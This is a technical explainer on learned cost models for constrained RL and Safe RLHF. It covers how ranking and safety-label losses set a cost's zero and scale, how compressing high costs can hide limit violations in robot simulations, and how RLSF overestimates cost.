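The cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell after the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It was 84.5% in the second round and 85.9% in the third, so the model put about one answer in seven on the wrong side of zero. Two annotators disagreed at roughly the same rate in *BeaverTails*, so part of the error may be in the labels.

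Dai and colleagues used the method to train Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023 that is now very old, in three rounds. On a set of evaluation prompts, human annotators rated 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Each round also added new data and new prompts, so the cost model doesn't account for all of the drop. A low share of harmful answers also doesn't show that the average score had the right size.

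Two further experiments varied the cost model. Without labels, the cost has no meaningful zero for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier, and the method reduces to subtracting the cost with a fixed weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than Safe RLHF. They also tried using a safety classifier's raw score as the cost, without any rankings, and this reduced harm much less.

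In a similar test, Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, and used either their highest or their average probability as the cost. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. It judged the Safe RLHF model's answers less harmful in 82.57% of cases, against 64.50% for the model trained with the highest probability and 59.07% for the one trained with the average. Some of the gap may come from how they combined the classifiers. Ji and colleagues note that an answer with problems in several categories isn't necessarily worse than an answer with a problem in only one.

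### Can rankings push a safe answer above zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that pairwise comparisons and safety labels work against each other in training. When annotators compare two harmless answers, the ranking term raises the cost of the slightly less harmless one, while its safety label should keep that cost below zero. But k answers to one prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons and, by their count, only k labels. With enough answers, they argue, the comparisons outweigh the labels and the safe answer ends up with a positive cost.

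Their example has five answers, which makes ten comparisons and five labels, a ratio of 2 to 1. To keep the algebra short, they consider only two scores. A very safe answer has a score fixed at −0.9. A second answer is also safe, but annotators always judge it more harmful than the first. Its score c has to minimise

−2 ln σ(c + 0.9) − ln σ(−c)

The first part pushes c up with strength 2(1 − σ(c + 0.9)), and the second pushes it down with strength σ(c). At c = 0.1 these strengths are 0.54 and 0.52, so they nearly balance. The minimum is at about c = 0.12, so the second answer has a positive cost even though it is labelled safe.

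The algebra is right, but the result depends on fixing the safer answer's score at −0.9. Training a cost model changes both scores, and nothing in the loss keeps the safer answer's score at that value. At the supposed solution, the ranking term pushes this score down with a strength of 0.53, and the safe label adds 0.29. Once it falls, the second answer's score can fall too without changing the ranking. The next table gives the losses for three pairs of scores, with the same 2 to 1 weighting and both labels included.

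| Safer answer | Second answer | Ranking loss (counted twice) | Two label losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 1.71 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| −10 | −5 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

If two answers are both safe and their order is consistent, all the losses shrink together as the scores move down and apart, so there is no trade-off between ranking and labels under any weighting. The same holds for any number of safe answers, since their scores can all be in the right order below zero.

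The 2 to 1 weighting isn't in the Safe RLHF loss either. In the formula above, each pair contributes one ranking term and two classification terms, so the ratio of ranking to classification terms is 1 to 2 for any number of answers. For example, five answers make ten pairs, which give ten ranking terms and twenty classification terms. Each answer appears in four pairs, and its label counts once in each. Pandit and colleagues count each label once per answer, which would be correct for a different loss.

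Suppose we keep the safer answer's cost fixed at −0.9 but give the second answer one label term for each comparison, as in the original loss. The balance condition becomes 1 − σ(c + 0.9) = σ(c), which gives c = −0.45, halfway between the safer answer's cost and zero. The second answer therefore stays safe even under the assumption that produced the counterexample.

This is true more generally. At a score of zero, the label pushes a safe answer's score down with a strength of 0.5. A comparison with a less harmful answer that scores below zero pushes it up with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), which is always less than 0.5. Each comparison comes with a label term, so the downward push is stronger at zero. Comparisons with unsafe answers only push the safe answer's score further down.

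Pandit and colleagues give a second calculation, in which a safe answer scores −0.92 and an unsafe one 2.61. The loss seems large because their ranking term treats the safe answer as the more harmful of the two. In the order that Dai and colleagues define, the ranking loss is 0.03 and the two label losses add up to 0.41, so the loss does not heavily penalize a correct ordering.

### When labels and rankings do conflict

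Real data can still contain conflicts. If annotators label an answer safe but rank it below one they labelled unsafe, the three terms for that pair can't all be small, and the best fit gives both answers a score of zero. The rule that harmless answers rank above harmful ones was meant to exclude such pairs. Without it, a team that collected labels and rankings from different people would probably get many of them.

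A more likely problem is that the network cannot give each answer its own score. For example, it might give the same score to answers that explain how to pick a lock and answers that mention lock picking only to advise against it. If three quarters of these answers are unsafe, fitting the labels alone gives them all a score of ln 3, or about 1.1, so the harmless quarter also has a positive cost. Fixing one score in the counterexample could be read as a crude version of this problem, because a shared representation can stop an answer's score from moving freely. On that reading, however, the cause is the network's limited ability to tell answers apart, and adding more answers per prompt might even help.

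Regularisation, a penalty on large scores, pulls all scores towards zero. Dai and colleagues used none in the first round and a coefficient of 0.01 on the mean squared score in the next two. For one pair of safe answers, the 0.01 coefficient gives best-fitting scores of about −5.4 and −2.5. With the 2 to 1 weighting, the scores would be −6.0 and −2.4, and the second would reach zero only if the coefficient were about 0.68, nearly seventy times as large. With the loss's actual weighting, no coefficient can move the second score past zero, because the penalty does not push on a score of zero.

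### A classifier without rankings

Even if the counterexample fails, a cost model trained only on labels might still work better. Pandit and colleagues built one by fine-tuning the last six layers of a 7-billion-parameter chat model on 2,500 prompt-answer pairs. People had labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the examples included jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers) and harmless answers containing alarming words. The cost model outputs an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the answer is unsafe.

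The Safe RLHF cost model reportedly reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF model gives this answer a score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the classifier gives it 0.005.

In a direct comparison, they trained their classifier on the Safe RLHF training data and tested both models on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test set.

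| Cost model | Safe answers recognised | Unsafe answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 |
| Classifier | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 |

Taken at face value, the Safe RLHF cost model got 57.8% of the labels right, which is hard to reconcile with the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues measured on their own test data. The errors all go in one direction, as they would if the zero were misplaced. If every score were a few points too high, or if the evaluation used the wrong threshold, the model would label every unsafe answer correctly but hardly any safe ones. A test at a single threshold can't distinguish a misplaced zero from an inability to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

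Another result fits a misplaced zero point. The older Safe RLHF cost model labeled far fewer answers safe than the classifier did, but its safe labels were about as reliable. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF language model, the cost model labeled 94 safe, and human experts agreed on 86 of those (91.5%). The classifier labeled 786 safe, and the experts agreed on 714 (90.8%).

On XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones, the classifier scored 0.91 on Safe RLHF's answers and the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07. Human judges scored 0.89. Harmless prompts make up 70% of the score's weight, so a cost model that calls everything unsafe gets a low score.

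Pandit and colleagues also trained language models with each cost model under two training objectives, the Lagrange multiplier and a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit. Human judges then read the models' answers to 200 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
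| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Classifier | Lagrange multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Replacing the cost model alone raised the share of safe answers by 14 points, and replacing the objective alone raised it by 10.5. The classifier clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show that leaving out the rankings was the reason. The classifier started from a newer model that already had safety training, and its data contained 200 jailbreak prompts modelled on the same benchmark. A fairer test would compare the two losses using the same data and starting model.

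The classifier's scale has a clear advantage for a limit on the average, because its zero and unit have a plain meaning if the probabilities are accurate. Their average is then the expected share of unsafe answers, and a limit of 0.05 means that at most 5% of answers may be unsafe. However, the scale's zero also depends on the annotation rules, which differ from those in *BeaverTails*. Pandit and colleagues count any answer that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user intended. For example, they labeled an answer unsafe because it suggested, for a dystopian novel, that citizens hide messages in works of art.

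However, the classifier doesn't distinguish degrees of harm, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. An insult and instructions for making a poison both have the label "unsafe", and a perfect classifier would give both a cost of 1. A language model could then replace ten insults with ten recipes for poison without changing its average cost. If the recipes' technical language made the classifier less sure that they were unsafe, the average would even fall. *BSO* (2026), a method that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe answer, also treats all unsafe answers as equally bad.

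Rankings retain some of this information, since annotators can mark the poison recipe as worse than the insult if both answer the same prompt. This may be why the cost model with rankings did better than classifiers in Ji and colleagues' experiments. When a classifier labels two answers unsafe with near certainty, it gives them nearly the same cost, so training does little to favor the milder one.

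## How can a perfect ranking give the wrong expected cost?

A cost model can order every pair of runs correctly, score every safe run below zero and every unsafe run above zero, and still put the average cost on the wrong side of the limit. This can happen because the order and the safety labels don't determine how far above zero an unsafe run should score.

### Ten runs

A robot makes ten runs under a cost limit of 20. The table shows their true costs and the scores from a learned model that places the limit at zero. The last row shows the scores (C − 20)/5, which keep the gaps between runs proportional to the gaps in true cost.

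| | | | | | | | | | | | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 60 | 100 | 22 |
| Learned score | −4 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2 | −1.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 2 | −1.7 |
| True spacing | −4 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2 | −1.6 | −0.4 | 8 | 16 | 0.4 |

The true mean cost is 22, so the policy breaks the limit. The learned model orders all 45 pairs correctly. It also labels all ten runs correctly, since only the runs that cost 60 and 100 have positive scores. Yet its scores average −1.7, which would put the policy well within the limit.

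The last two rows differ only in the scores of the two unsafe runs. In true costs, the eight safe runs total 100 points below the limit and the two unsafe runs total 120 points above it, for a net excess of 20, or 2 per run. In the learned scores, one unit represents 5 points of true cost below the limit but 40 points above it, so one point of margin in a safe run cancels eight points of excess in an unsafe one. The safe runs therefore contribute −20 and the unsafe runs only +3.

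Adding a constant to every score doesn't fix this. Adding 1.8 would raise the mean of the ten runs to 0.1, which would correctly show a violation. But a policy whose runs all cost 15 would then average 0.8 instead of −1, and would appear to break a limit that it keeps. The size of the error depends on how a policy's cost varies across its runs. If every run cost 22, the true mean would be the same as for the ten runs, but the original learned scores would average 0.05, which is correctly above zero.

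### The curvature rule

Let x = C − d be the amount by which a run's cost C exceeds the limit d, and let g(x) be the run's learned score. If the ranking is correct, g is increasing, and if the labels are correct, g(0) = 0. The true constraint is E[x] ≤ 0, while the learned constraint is E[g(x)] ≤ 0.

If g is a straight line, g(x) = ax with a positive, then E[g(x)] = aE[x]. The two averages have the same sign, so the verdict is right for any unit a.

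If g is concave, its slope falls as x grows, so each further point of cost adds less to the score. The learned scores in the example are of this kind, with a slope of 1/5 below the limit and 1/40 above it. Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages, then gives

E[g(x)] ≤ g(E[x])

For a policy exactly at the limit, E[x] = 0, so E[g(x)] ≤ g(0) = 0 and the policy looks safe. If its costs vary over a range where g is curved, the learned average is strictly below zero, and some policies that break the limit also look safe. A concave g never makes a safe policy look unsafe, because E[x] ≤ 0 implies E[g(x)] ≤ 0.

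If g is convex, meaning its slope rises with x, the inequality is reversed. A policy whose expected cost is at the limit but whose costs vary then looks unsafe. Every policy that exceeds the limit fails the learned test, but so do some that stay within it, so the designers lose reward without gaining safety.

The learned cost g is right for every possible policy only if it is a straight line. Suppose a policy has two outcomes, one u points above the limit with probability v/(u + v) and one v points below it with probability u/(u + v). Its true average is at the limit. Its learned average is zero only if g(u)/u equals g(−v)/(−v), meaning g has the same average slope on both sides of zero. If this holds for all u and v, g is a straight line.

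*SteinGate* (2026), a method for controlling rare high costs, measures a policy's risk as E[h(C)], the average of a function h of the cost C. Designers can choose h to target particular parts of the cost distribution. A cost model trained on comparisons also applies a function to the true cost, but no one chose the shape of that function.

A scale can also flatten at both ends, which makes it convex below the limit and concave above it, so Jensen's inequality alone doesn't determine the direction of the error. Suppose the score is ln(1 + |x|) for runs above the limit and −ln(1 + |x|) for runs below it. If costs are symmetric around their mean, the verdict is always right, because the scale compresses both ends equally. But the extremes in the ten runs are on the high-cost side, and the mean score is −1.2, so the runs again look safe.

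Now suppose the limit is 50, nine runs cost 54 and one costs 0. The true mean is 48.6, which is within the limit, but the mean score is +1.1 because the compression shrinks the last run's large distance below the limit. The sign of the error therefore depends on the skew of the costs. When costs can't be negative, a run can be at most d points below a limit of d but may be much further above it, so with a low limit the extreme costs tend to be above the limit, which is the dangerous side.

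### Why a few runs can dominate the average

The curvature rule is proved, but it applies to real training only if costs have rare extremes and learned scores compress those extremes, and both are empirical questions.

Li and colleagues attribute the extreme costs to chains of collisions. They say a robot is more likely to be in a dangerous position shortly after hitting an obstacle, so one collision leads to others and the total cost grows. They don't test this explanation.

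There is a statistical reason to expect some such dependence between steps. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes a toy game in which a spy carries out 100 missions and leaves a random number of traces on each. The total number of traces is close to normally distributed because it is the sum of many independent amounts. A robot's total cost would be too, if the robot had an independent 1.9% chance of incurring a cost of 1 at each of 1,000 steps. Its mean cost would be 19, and the worst tenth of its runs would average only about 27.

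A small share of runs can account for most of a policy's average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested trained policies on 100 runs each in Safety-Gymnasium, using the simulator's true costs. In the Goal task, policies trained with CPO, a standard algorithm for constrained problems, had a mean cost of 19 under a limit of 25. The worst tenth of their runs averaged 139, which contributed 13.9 of the 19 points, or nearly three quarters. In a task where the robot pushes a box, one method had a mean of 20 and a worst tenth averaging 204, so practically all the cost came from one run in ten.

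Another test used two hazards instead of the usual number. Of 100 runs, 94 stayed within the limit of 25, yet the worst ten averaged 116. Four of those ten were within the limit, so the other six must have averaged at least 177. (This was a single training run, and the policy earned almost no reward.)

It is less clear that collisions cause further collisions. Yang and colleagues saw robots early in training enter a hazard and get stuck there, which adds cost at every step. Tetteh and Fleming found that violations occurred during much of the worst navigation runs. Both observations fit the idea that one collision leads to others. But the simulator also creates a new layout for each run, and an unusually difficult layout could raise the cost throughout the run on its own.

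Li and colleagues also cite their own earlier paper, *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2024), as evidence of heavy tails, but it is weak support. They trained robots under a cost limit of 15. With the ordinary Lagrangian method, the average cost was near the limit while the 90th percentile was well above it. Any distribution with enough spread would give this result, including a symmetric one. The asymmetry they describe is in how that percentile moves during training, not in how costs vary between runs.

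Some policies have no long tail of costs. With the older Safety Gym version of the Goal task, Yang and colleagues measured a mean cost of 24.5 for PPO with a multiplier, and an average of 30.1 over the worst half of its runs. If the costs at each step were independent, that second average would be about 28. In a task where a two-legged simulated cheetah has to stay below a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming found two clusters of runs, one with low costs and one with high costs. For one policy, 85 of 200 runs had a cost above 250.

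The rules of a task can also limit how high the cost gets. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) models outcomes with a normal distribution, which has light tails, and argues that this isn't very restrictive because a collision sets a lower bound on the reward. Safety-Gymnasium runs end after at most 1,000 steps, so their costs are bounded too. "Heavy-tailed" here means that a few runs contribute much of the average, which is looser than the mathematical definition.

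### Why training may compress high costs

Li and colleagues observed the compression in the Goal task. They plotted the distribution of true costs for 5,000 runs, along with the distributions of scores from several cost models. The true costs had a long right tail. The scores from an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with safety labels were roughly symmetric, and their mean fell below the limit even though the true mean was above it. This is direct evidence, but it comes from one task and from normalised, smoothed curves.

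One possible cause is that the gradient from a safety label shrinks as a score moves further onto the correct side. For an unsafe run, the gradient's magnitude is 1 − σ(Ĉ), which is 0.27 at a score of 1 and 0.0003 at a score of 8. If the score starts at zero, only the label acts on it, and training takes small steps of gradient descent, the training time needed to reach a score c is proportional to e^c + c − 1.

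| Score reached | Relative training time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8.4 |
| 8 | about 3,000 |
| 16 | about 8.9 million |

The two unsafe runs in the first table would need scores of 8 and 16 to keep the true spacing, but training that stopped after 10 units of time would leave both at about 2. Comparisons also push the scores apart, but this push also weakens as the gaps widen. Li and colleagues used Adam, a training algorithm that partly makes up for small gradients, but they also stopped training early to avoid overfitting.

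Longer training wouldn't necessarily recover the spacing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a linear model is trained with logistic loss on data it can fit without error, its weights slowly approach the direction of the maximum-margin solution. That solution makes the narrowest gap as wide as possible for a given overall size of the weights.

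Their theorem applies to the ten runs if each run has its own adjustable score and the data contain every comparison and every label. The narrowest gaps are between neighbouring runs, and between zero and the runs nearest to it. The scores of the safe runs then approach the proportions −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, and those of the unsafe runs approach 1 and 2. The mean in these units is −3.3, so the policy still looks safe. Only the order and labels of the true costs affect the result, so unsafe runs that cost 21 and 22 would also end up at 1 and 2.

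A neural network doesn't have a separate score for every run, and the theorem covers deep networks only in a restricted setting. In the robot tasks, the network scores each step and adds up the scores. If it learned to give every hazard step the same cost and every other step the same lower cost, the total for runs of equal length would be a linear function of the true cost, and the compression would disappear. The network could learn these two costs from mild runs and apply them to severe ones. Only experiments can show whether it does, and the Goal result suggests that it may not.

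Label noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula would reveal the spacing between the true values. Sun and colleagues prove that neural-network reward models can then recover those values up to a constant, given enough comparisons. But the proof doesn't apply to the robot and driving experiments of Li and colleagues, because their labels came from a program that compared true costs without error.

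Large gaps would be hard to measure even with suitable noise, but the errors can go in either direction, so they don't by themselves make the estimates of high costs too low. Compression happens only when something favours small scores, such as early stopping or a penalty on large scores.

### How the error passes through the multiplier

Suppose the multiplier λ is 0.5 and its step size η is 0.1. The ten runs have a mean learned cost of −1.7, so λ falls to 0.33 and the policy is penalized less for unsafe runs. With the true spacing, the mean would be 0.4 and λ would rise to 0.54.

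Suppose the policy can change only how often severe runs occur. As in the example, safe runs have a mean cost of 7.5 and a mean score of −2.5, and severe runs have a mean cost of 80 and a mean score of 1.5. Suppose also that severe runs earn more reward, perhaps because the robot drives straight through hazards.

| Share of severe runs | True mean cost | Mean learned cost | λ with true costs | λ with learned costs |
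|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.8 | −2.1 | Falls | Falls |
| 20% | 22 | −1.7 | Rises | Falls |
| 40% | 36.5 | −0.9 | Rises | Falls |
| 62.5% | 52.8 | 0 | Rises | Stays the same |
| 70% | 58.3 | 0.3 | Rises | Rises |

With true costs, λ starts to rise once more than about 17% of runs are severe, but with learned costs it keeps falling, and the policy can become more reckless until 62.5% are severe. At that point the learned mean is zero and λ stops changing. If training settles there, the true mean is 52.8, more than two and a half times the limit, even though the constraint appears exactly satisfied in the training log. If λ reaches zero earlier, the policy maximises reward alone. The example assumes that the cost model stays fixed while the policy changes, which may not be true if people label new runs during training.

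Compression also distorts the policy update, which adding a constant to every cost does not. Cutting the cost of a very bad run from 100 to 60 lowers its learned score by one unit, the same as cutting the cost of a safe run from 10 to 5. For a given λ, the policy therefore has the same incentive to make either cut. A limit on the average learned cost also favours policies that concentrate their cost in a few severe runs, since those runs add little to that average.

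In robot navigation, Li and colleagues found that the learned mean cost settled near zero while the true cost stayed above the limit, as predicted. However, their cost models were only 82% to 85% accurate, so ranking or labelling errors may also have contributed.

The effect on the multiplier can occur even when costs aren't learned from comparisons. Yang and colleagues gave their algorithms the simulator's true cost for each step, but the algorithms had to estimate future costs from these. One version estimated future costs with a normal distribution. In the Goal task, its multiplier quickly settled at a small value, even though the final policy's mean cost was 40.4, above the limit of 25. Yang and colleagues suggest that the estimated cost had converged to a value below the limit, so the algorithm stopped making the policy safer. A version that estimated the whole shape of the cost distribution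 reached a mean cost of 23.4.

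## How large is the error in simulated control tasks?

This error is easy to measure in simulators, because they record the true cost of every run even when the policy learns from a cost model. Li and colleagues trained policies on learned costs in eight simulated tasks and compared the policies' true costs with the limits. They mainly wanted to test a remedy, the dead zone, but they also tested a standard Bradley-Terry cost model and an older method based on yes-or-no labels.

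### The experiment

Six of the tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. In HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, a simulated body has to run forward as fast as it can, and each step above a speed threshold incurs a cost of 1. In Goal, Push and Button, a small robot has to reach a target, push a box to a target or press the right button, and each collision incurs a cost of 1. Button is the hardest of these three, partly because some of its obstacles move. In the other two tasks, a car has to change lanes or get past a blocked road, and it incurs a cost for leaving the road, speeding or getting too close to other cars.

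A program generated all the feedback from the true costs, so the feedback contained no mistakes. It compared the costs of two runs to decide which was worse, and compared each run's cost with the limit to label it safe or unsafe. Every method had a budget of 20,000 queries. Li and colleagues' method used 18,000 before policy training and 2,000 during it, while they describe the competing methods as fully online. The runs for the first 18,000 queries came from an agent trained on the true costs, which nobody would have in a real application.

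The standard cost model used the Safe RLHF loss, with comparisons and safety labels, and its learned limit was zero. Li and colleagues trained the policies using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. As a benchmark, they also trained policies with the same algorithm on the simulator's true costs, which helps to distinguish errors in the learned costs from the effects of a multiplier that adjusts slowly. They trained each policy five times with different random seeds.

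### True costs and limits

The table gives the average true cost of the final policies.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Trained on standard model | Standard model relative to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 ± 0.91 | 5.58 ± 2.14 | +12% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 ± 1.02 | 4.91 ± 1.11 | −2% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 ± 1.93 | 5.89 ± 2.05 | +18% |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 ± 1.91 | 26.97 ± 2.62 | +35% |
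| Push | 35 | 36.17 ± 5.00 | 41.85 ± 5.65 | +20% |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 ± 5.20 | 50.78 ± 8.10 | +27% |

The standard model's policies exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks, all except Walker2d. They also consistently exceeded the limit of 0.1 in both driving tasks.

The locomotion results are weak evidence. An excess of 0.58 in HalfCheetah means the body moved too fast for about half a step more per run than the limit allows. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five runs, the excess is about six standard errors in Goal and about three in Push and Button, but no more than one in HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

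The benchmark policies also slightly exceeded the limit in Humanoid, Goal and Push, so the difference from the benchmark is a fairer measure of the error caused by the cost model. That difference is 6.3 points in Goal, 5.7 in Push and 12.5 in Button. It is clear only in Goal and Button, because in Push it is less than two standard errors.

Li and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a limit of 20 in every task, which gives a second measurement of the error. They did this to justify using different limits, because the tighter limit made Push and Button so hard that all methods earned little reward. The standard model's policies exceeded the limit in all six tasks, with true costs of 20.43 in Walker2d, 21.84 in Humanoid, 22.50 in HalfCheetah, 25.72 in Button and about 28 in Push. The Goal result is the same as before. The benchmark's costs ranged from 18.50 to 20.78. In Button, the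 standard model's policies exceeded the limit by 29%, close to the 27% under the looser limit.

The policies gained little reward by breaking the limit. In Goal, the standard model's policy had a return (total reward) 3% higher than the benchmark's and a cost 30% higher. In Push, its return was lower, at 4.09 against 4.77, and its cost was higher. If the cost model had only loosened the limit, one would expect the extra collisions to come with more reward. The Push result may be due to chance, or the cost model may give the policy poor guidance about which collisions matter most.

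### Accurate rankings, broken limits

According to the cost model, these policies were close to the limit. The average learned cost was 0.12 in Goal and −0.51 in Button, against a learned limit of zero. In Push it was 1.62 ± 0.46, so the policy did not quite meet even the learned limit. A slow multiplier may explain part of the excess there, but it is hard to say how much, because a learned cost of 1.62 has no known equivalent in collisions.

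The standard model ranked 85% of pairs correctly in Goal, 84% in Push and 82% in Button. In Button, the model with the dead zone was slightly less accurate, at 80%, but only the standard model's policy broke the limit. Someone choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore have picked the standard model. The standard model's relative excess was also largest in Goal, where its ranking was most accurate. These differences in accuracy are only a few points, so they don't show that better ranking makes the excess worse.

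One reason is that ranking accuracy counts every pair equally. Misordering two runs that cost 18 and 19 lowers accuracy as much as misordering two that cost 18 and 180, though the first mistake may barely affect the average and the second could hide a serious violation. And if the model scores the run that costs 180 only slightly above the one that costs 18, the pair still counts as fully correct.

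Still, the standard model misranked about one pair in six, so wrong spacing may not explain all of the excess. A cleaner test would apply a concave function to the simulator's true costs, keep zero at the limit, and train a policy on the result. Every ranking and safety label would then be correct, so any excess over the benchmark would come from compressing high costs.

Li and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of learned costs with the true one, using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution has to move to become the other. For the standard model, the distance was 42.7 in Goal, 36.5 in Push and 78.8 in Button. Across methods, a smaller distance usually went with a final cost closer to the limit. A misplaced zero or a wrong unit also increases the distance, so it doesn't isolate errors in the spacing either. In the blocked-road task, the distance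 was 6.0 for the standard model and 5.9 for the model with the dead zone, although only the standard model's policy exceeded the limit.

In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Li and colleagues write that standard models often underestimate real-world risks. The control experiments can't establish this because no person labelled the runs. When Li and colleagues randomly corrupted 10% of the preference labels, the standard model's distance from the true distribution in Goal rose from 42.7 to 60.1. With 30% corrupted, it was 79.6. Human mistakes are probably less random, for instance because close comparisons are harder.

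### A cost model that errs on the safe side

The older method in the comparison, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), made the opposite error. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) introduced it in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. Li and colleagues describe RLSF as a Bradley-Terry method, but it learns from yes-or-no labels and doesn't need comparisons. It assumes that the cost limit is known and that every step costs either 0 or 1, which fixes the zero and the unit in advance. The cost model only has to classify each step as safe or unsafe.

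An evaluator watches a whole run, which the method then divides into segments of equal length. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. This product is close to zero for long segments, about 0.00004 for a thousand steps that are each 99% likely to be safe. Chirra and colleagues found that training on such products was unstable.

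They therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. A step gets a cost of 1 if steps like it occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. With error-free labels, a truly unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so with enough data the classifier always recognises it. A harmless step can occur in both kinds. The error in the expected cost is then

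E[learned cost] − E[true cost] = expected number of safe steps counted as unsafe

(leaving out the discount factor). This number can't be negative, so a policy that stays within the limit on learned costs also stays within it on true costs. Chirra and colleagues prove this assuming that the feedback covers every state. The error is guaranteed to be zero only when each segment is a single step.

Long segments can make the error very large. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, and all safe steps look alike to the classifier. A run of 1,000 steps then has a true expected cost of 10.

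| Segment length | Safe steps that get an unsafe label | Learned cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10 |
| 10 | 9% | 10 |
| 50 | 39% | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 1,000 |

The classifier counts every safe step as unsafe once more than half of them are labeled unsafe, which in this example happens at a length of 70. A real classifier can distinguish a step near an obstacle from a step on empty floor, so its error would grow more gradually.

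Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's poor results in their experiment to feedback on long segments, such as whole runs. They gave RLSF the true limit, so its learned costs should have settled at or below the limits in the next table.

| Task | Limit | Learned cost | True cost | Return | Return with true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 89.52 | 8.20 | 5.78 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 80.48 | 20.05 | 1.07 | 4.77 |
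| Button | 40 | 78.04 | 4.26 | −2.01 | 8.96 |

In Goal, the policy's learned cost was eleven times its true cost. If the model classified every unsafe step correctly, it must also have classified about 81 safe steps per run as unsafe. The policy's true cost was well within the limit, but its learned cost was far above it, so the multiplier kept pushing the cost down and the policy lost three quarters of its reward. The error was smaller in the locomotion tasks, where true costs were between 3.26 and 4.05 under a limit of 5.

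RLSF's ranking accuracy in Goal was 83%, two points below the standard model's. Li and colleagues measured this accuracy by adding up the classifier's graded scores for each step, but they trained the policy on costs rounded to 0 or 1. A safe step with a 51% estimated chance of being unsafe hardly affects a run's graded score relative to other runs, but it adds a full point to the learned cost.

The original experiments on RLSF had much better results, with final costs close to or below the limits. As in the later comparison, a program supplied the labels. For Goal and Push, Chirra and colleagues used single-step segments because the robot touches the small obstacles only briefly.

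| Task | Limit | RLSF, average of six runs | Trained on true costs, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 40 | 35.08 | 34.19 |
| Car Goal | 40 | 41.25 | 41.67 |
| Point Push | 35 | 30.51 | 26.08 |
| Car Push | 35 | 27.69 | 20.53 |

In the Goal task with the Point robot, RLSF's return was 24.65, compared with 26.16 for the best run with true costs. The learned costs could also be used to train a different robot. A four-legged robot that learned Goal with the Point robot's cost model had a true cost of 37.31, under the limit of 40. When it trained on true costs instead, its cost was 40.86.

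This success required about 7.9 million labels in Point Goal, where the evaluator labelled an average of 7,892 runs, each with 1,000 single-step segments. Li and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries. The two experiments are compatible, because labels on single steps can recover absolute costs of 0 and 1, while fewer labels on long segments can exaggerate them severely.

Chirra and colleagues had seen the problem when they lengthened the segments in Point Goal. The overestimate became much larger than in Circle, where the robot has to stay between two boundaries, and performance fell. Whole runs worked as segments in several tasks with a limit of zero. In Walker2d, for example, the policy violated the speed limit on only 0.05% of steps. This may be because a policy aiming for no violations produces many completely safe runs, which give the classifier examples of safe steps. Under a limit of 20,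 even an acceptable run usually contains unsafe steps.

Overestimates of cost can also persist because the policy avoids areas that the cost model wrongly marks as unsafe, so no new feedback corrects the mistake. The policy does visit areas that the model wrongly marks as safe, and so receives corrections there. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why policies became too cautious when only recent feedback was kept.

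Raising the limit to offset the bias increased the reward in the Car version of Circle. But choosing a safe increase requires knowing the size of the bias, because an increase larger than the bias removes the guarantee. The bias also depends on how often a policy visits the misclassified steps, so the right increase for one policy may be wrong for another.

### Tests by other groups

The standard model's results in the eight tasks come from a single research group. Several other groups have tested related methods offline, where the policy learns only from a fixed set of recorded runs, and their results are more mixed.

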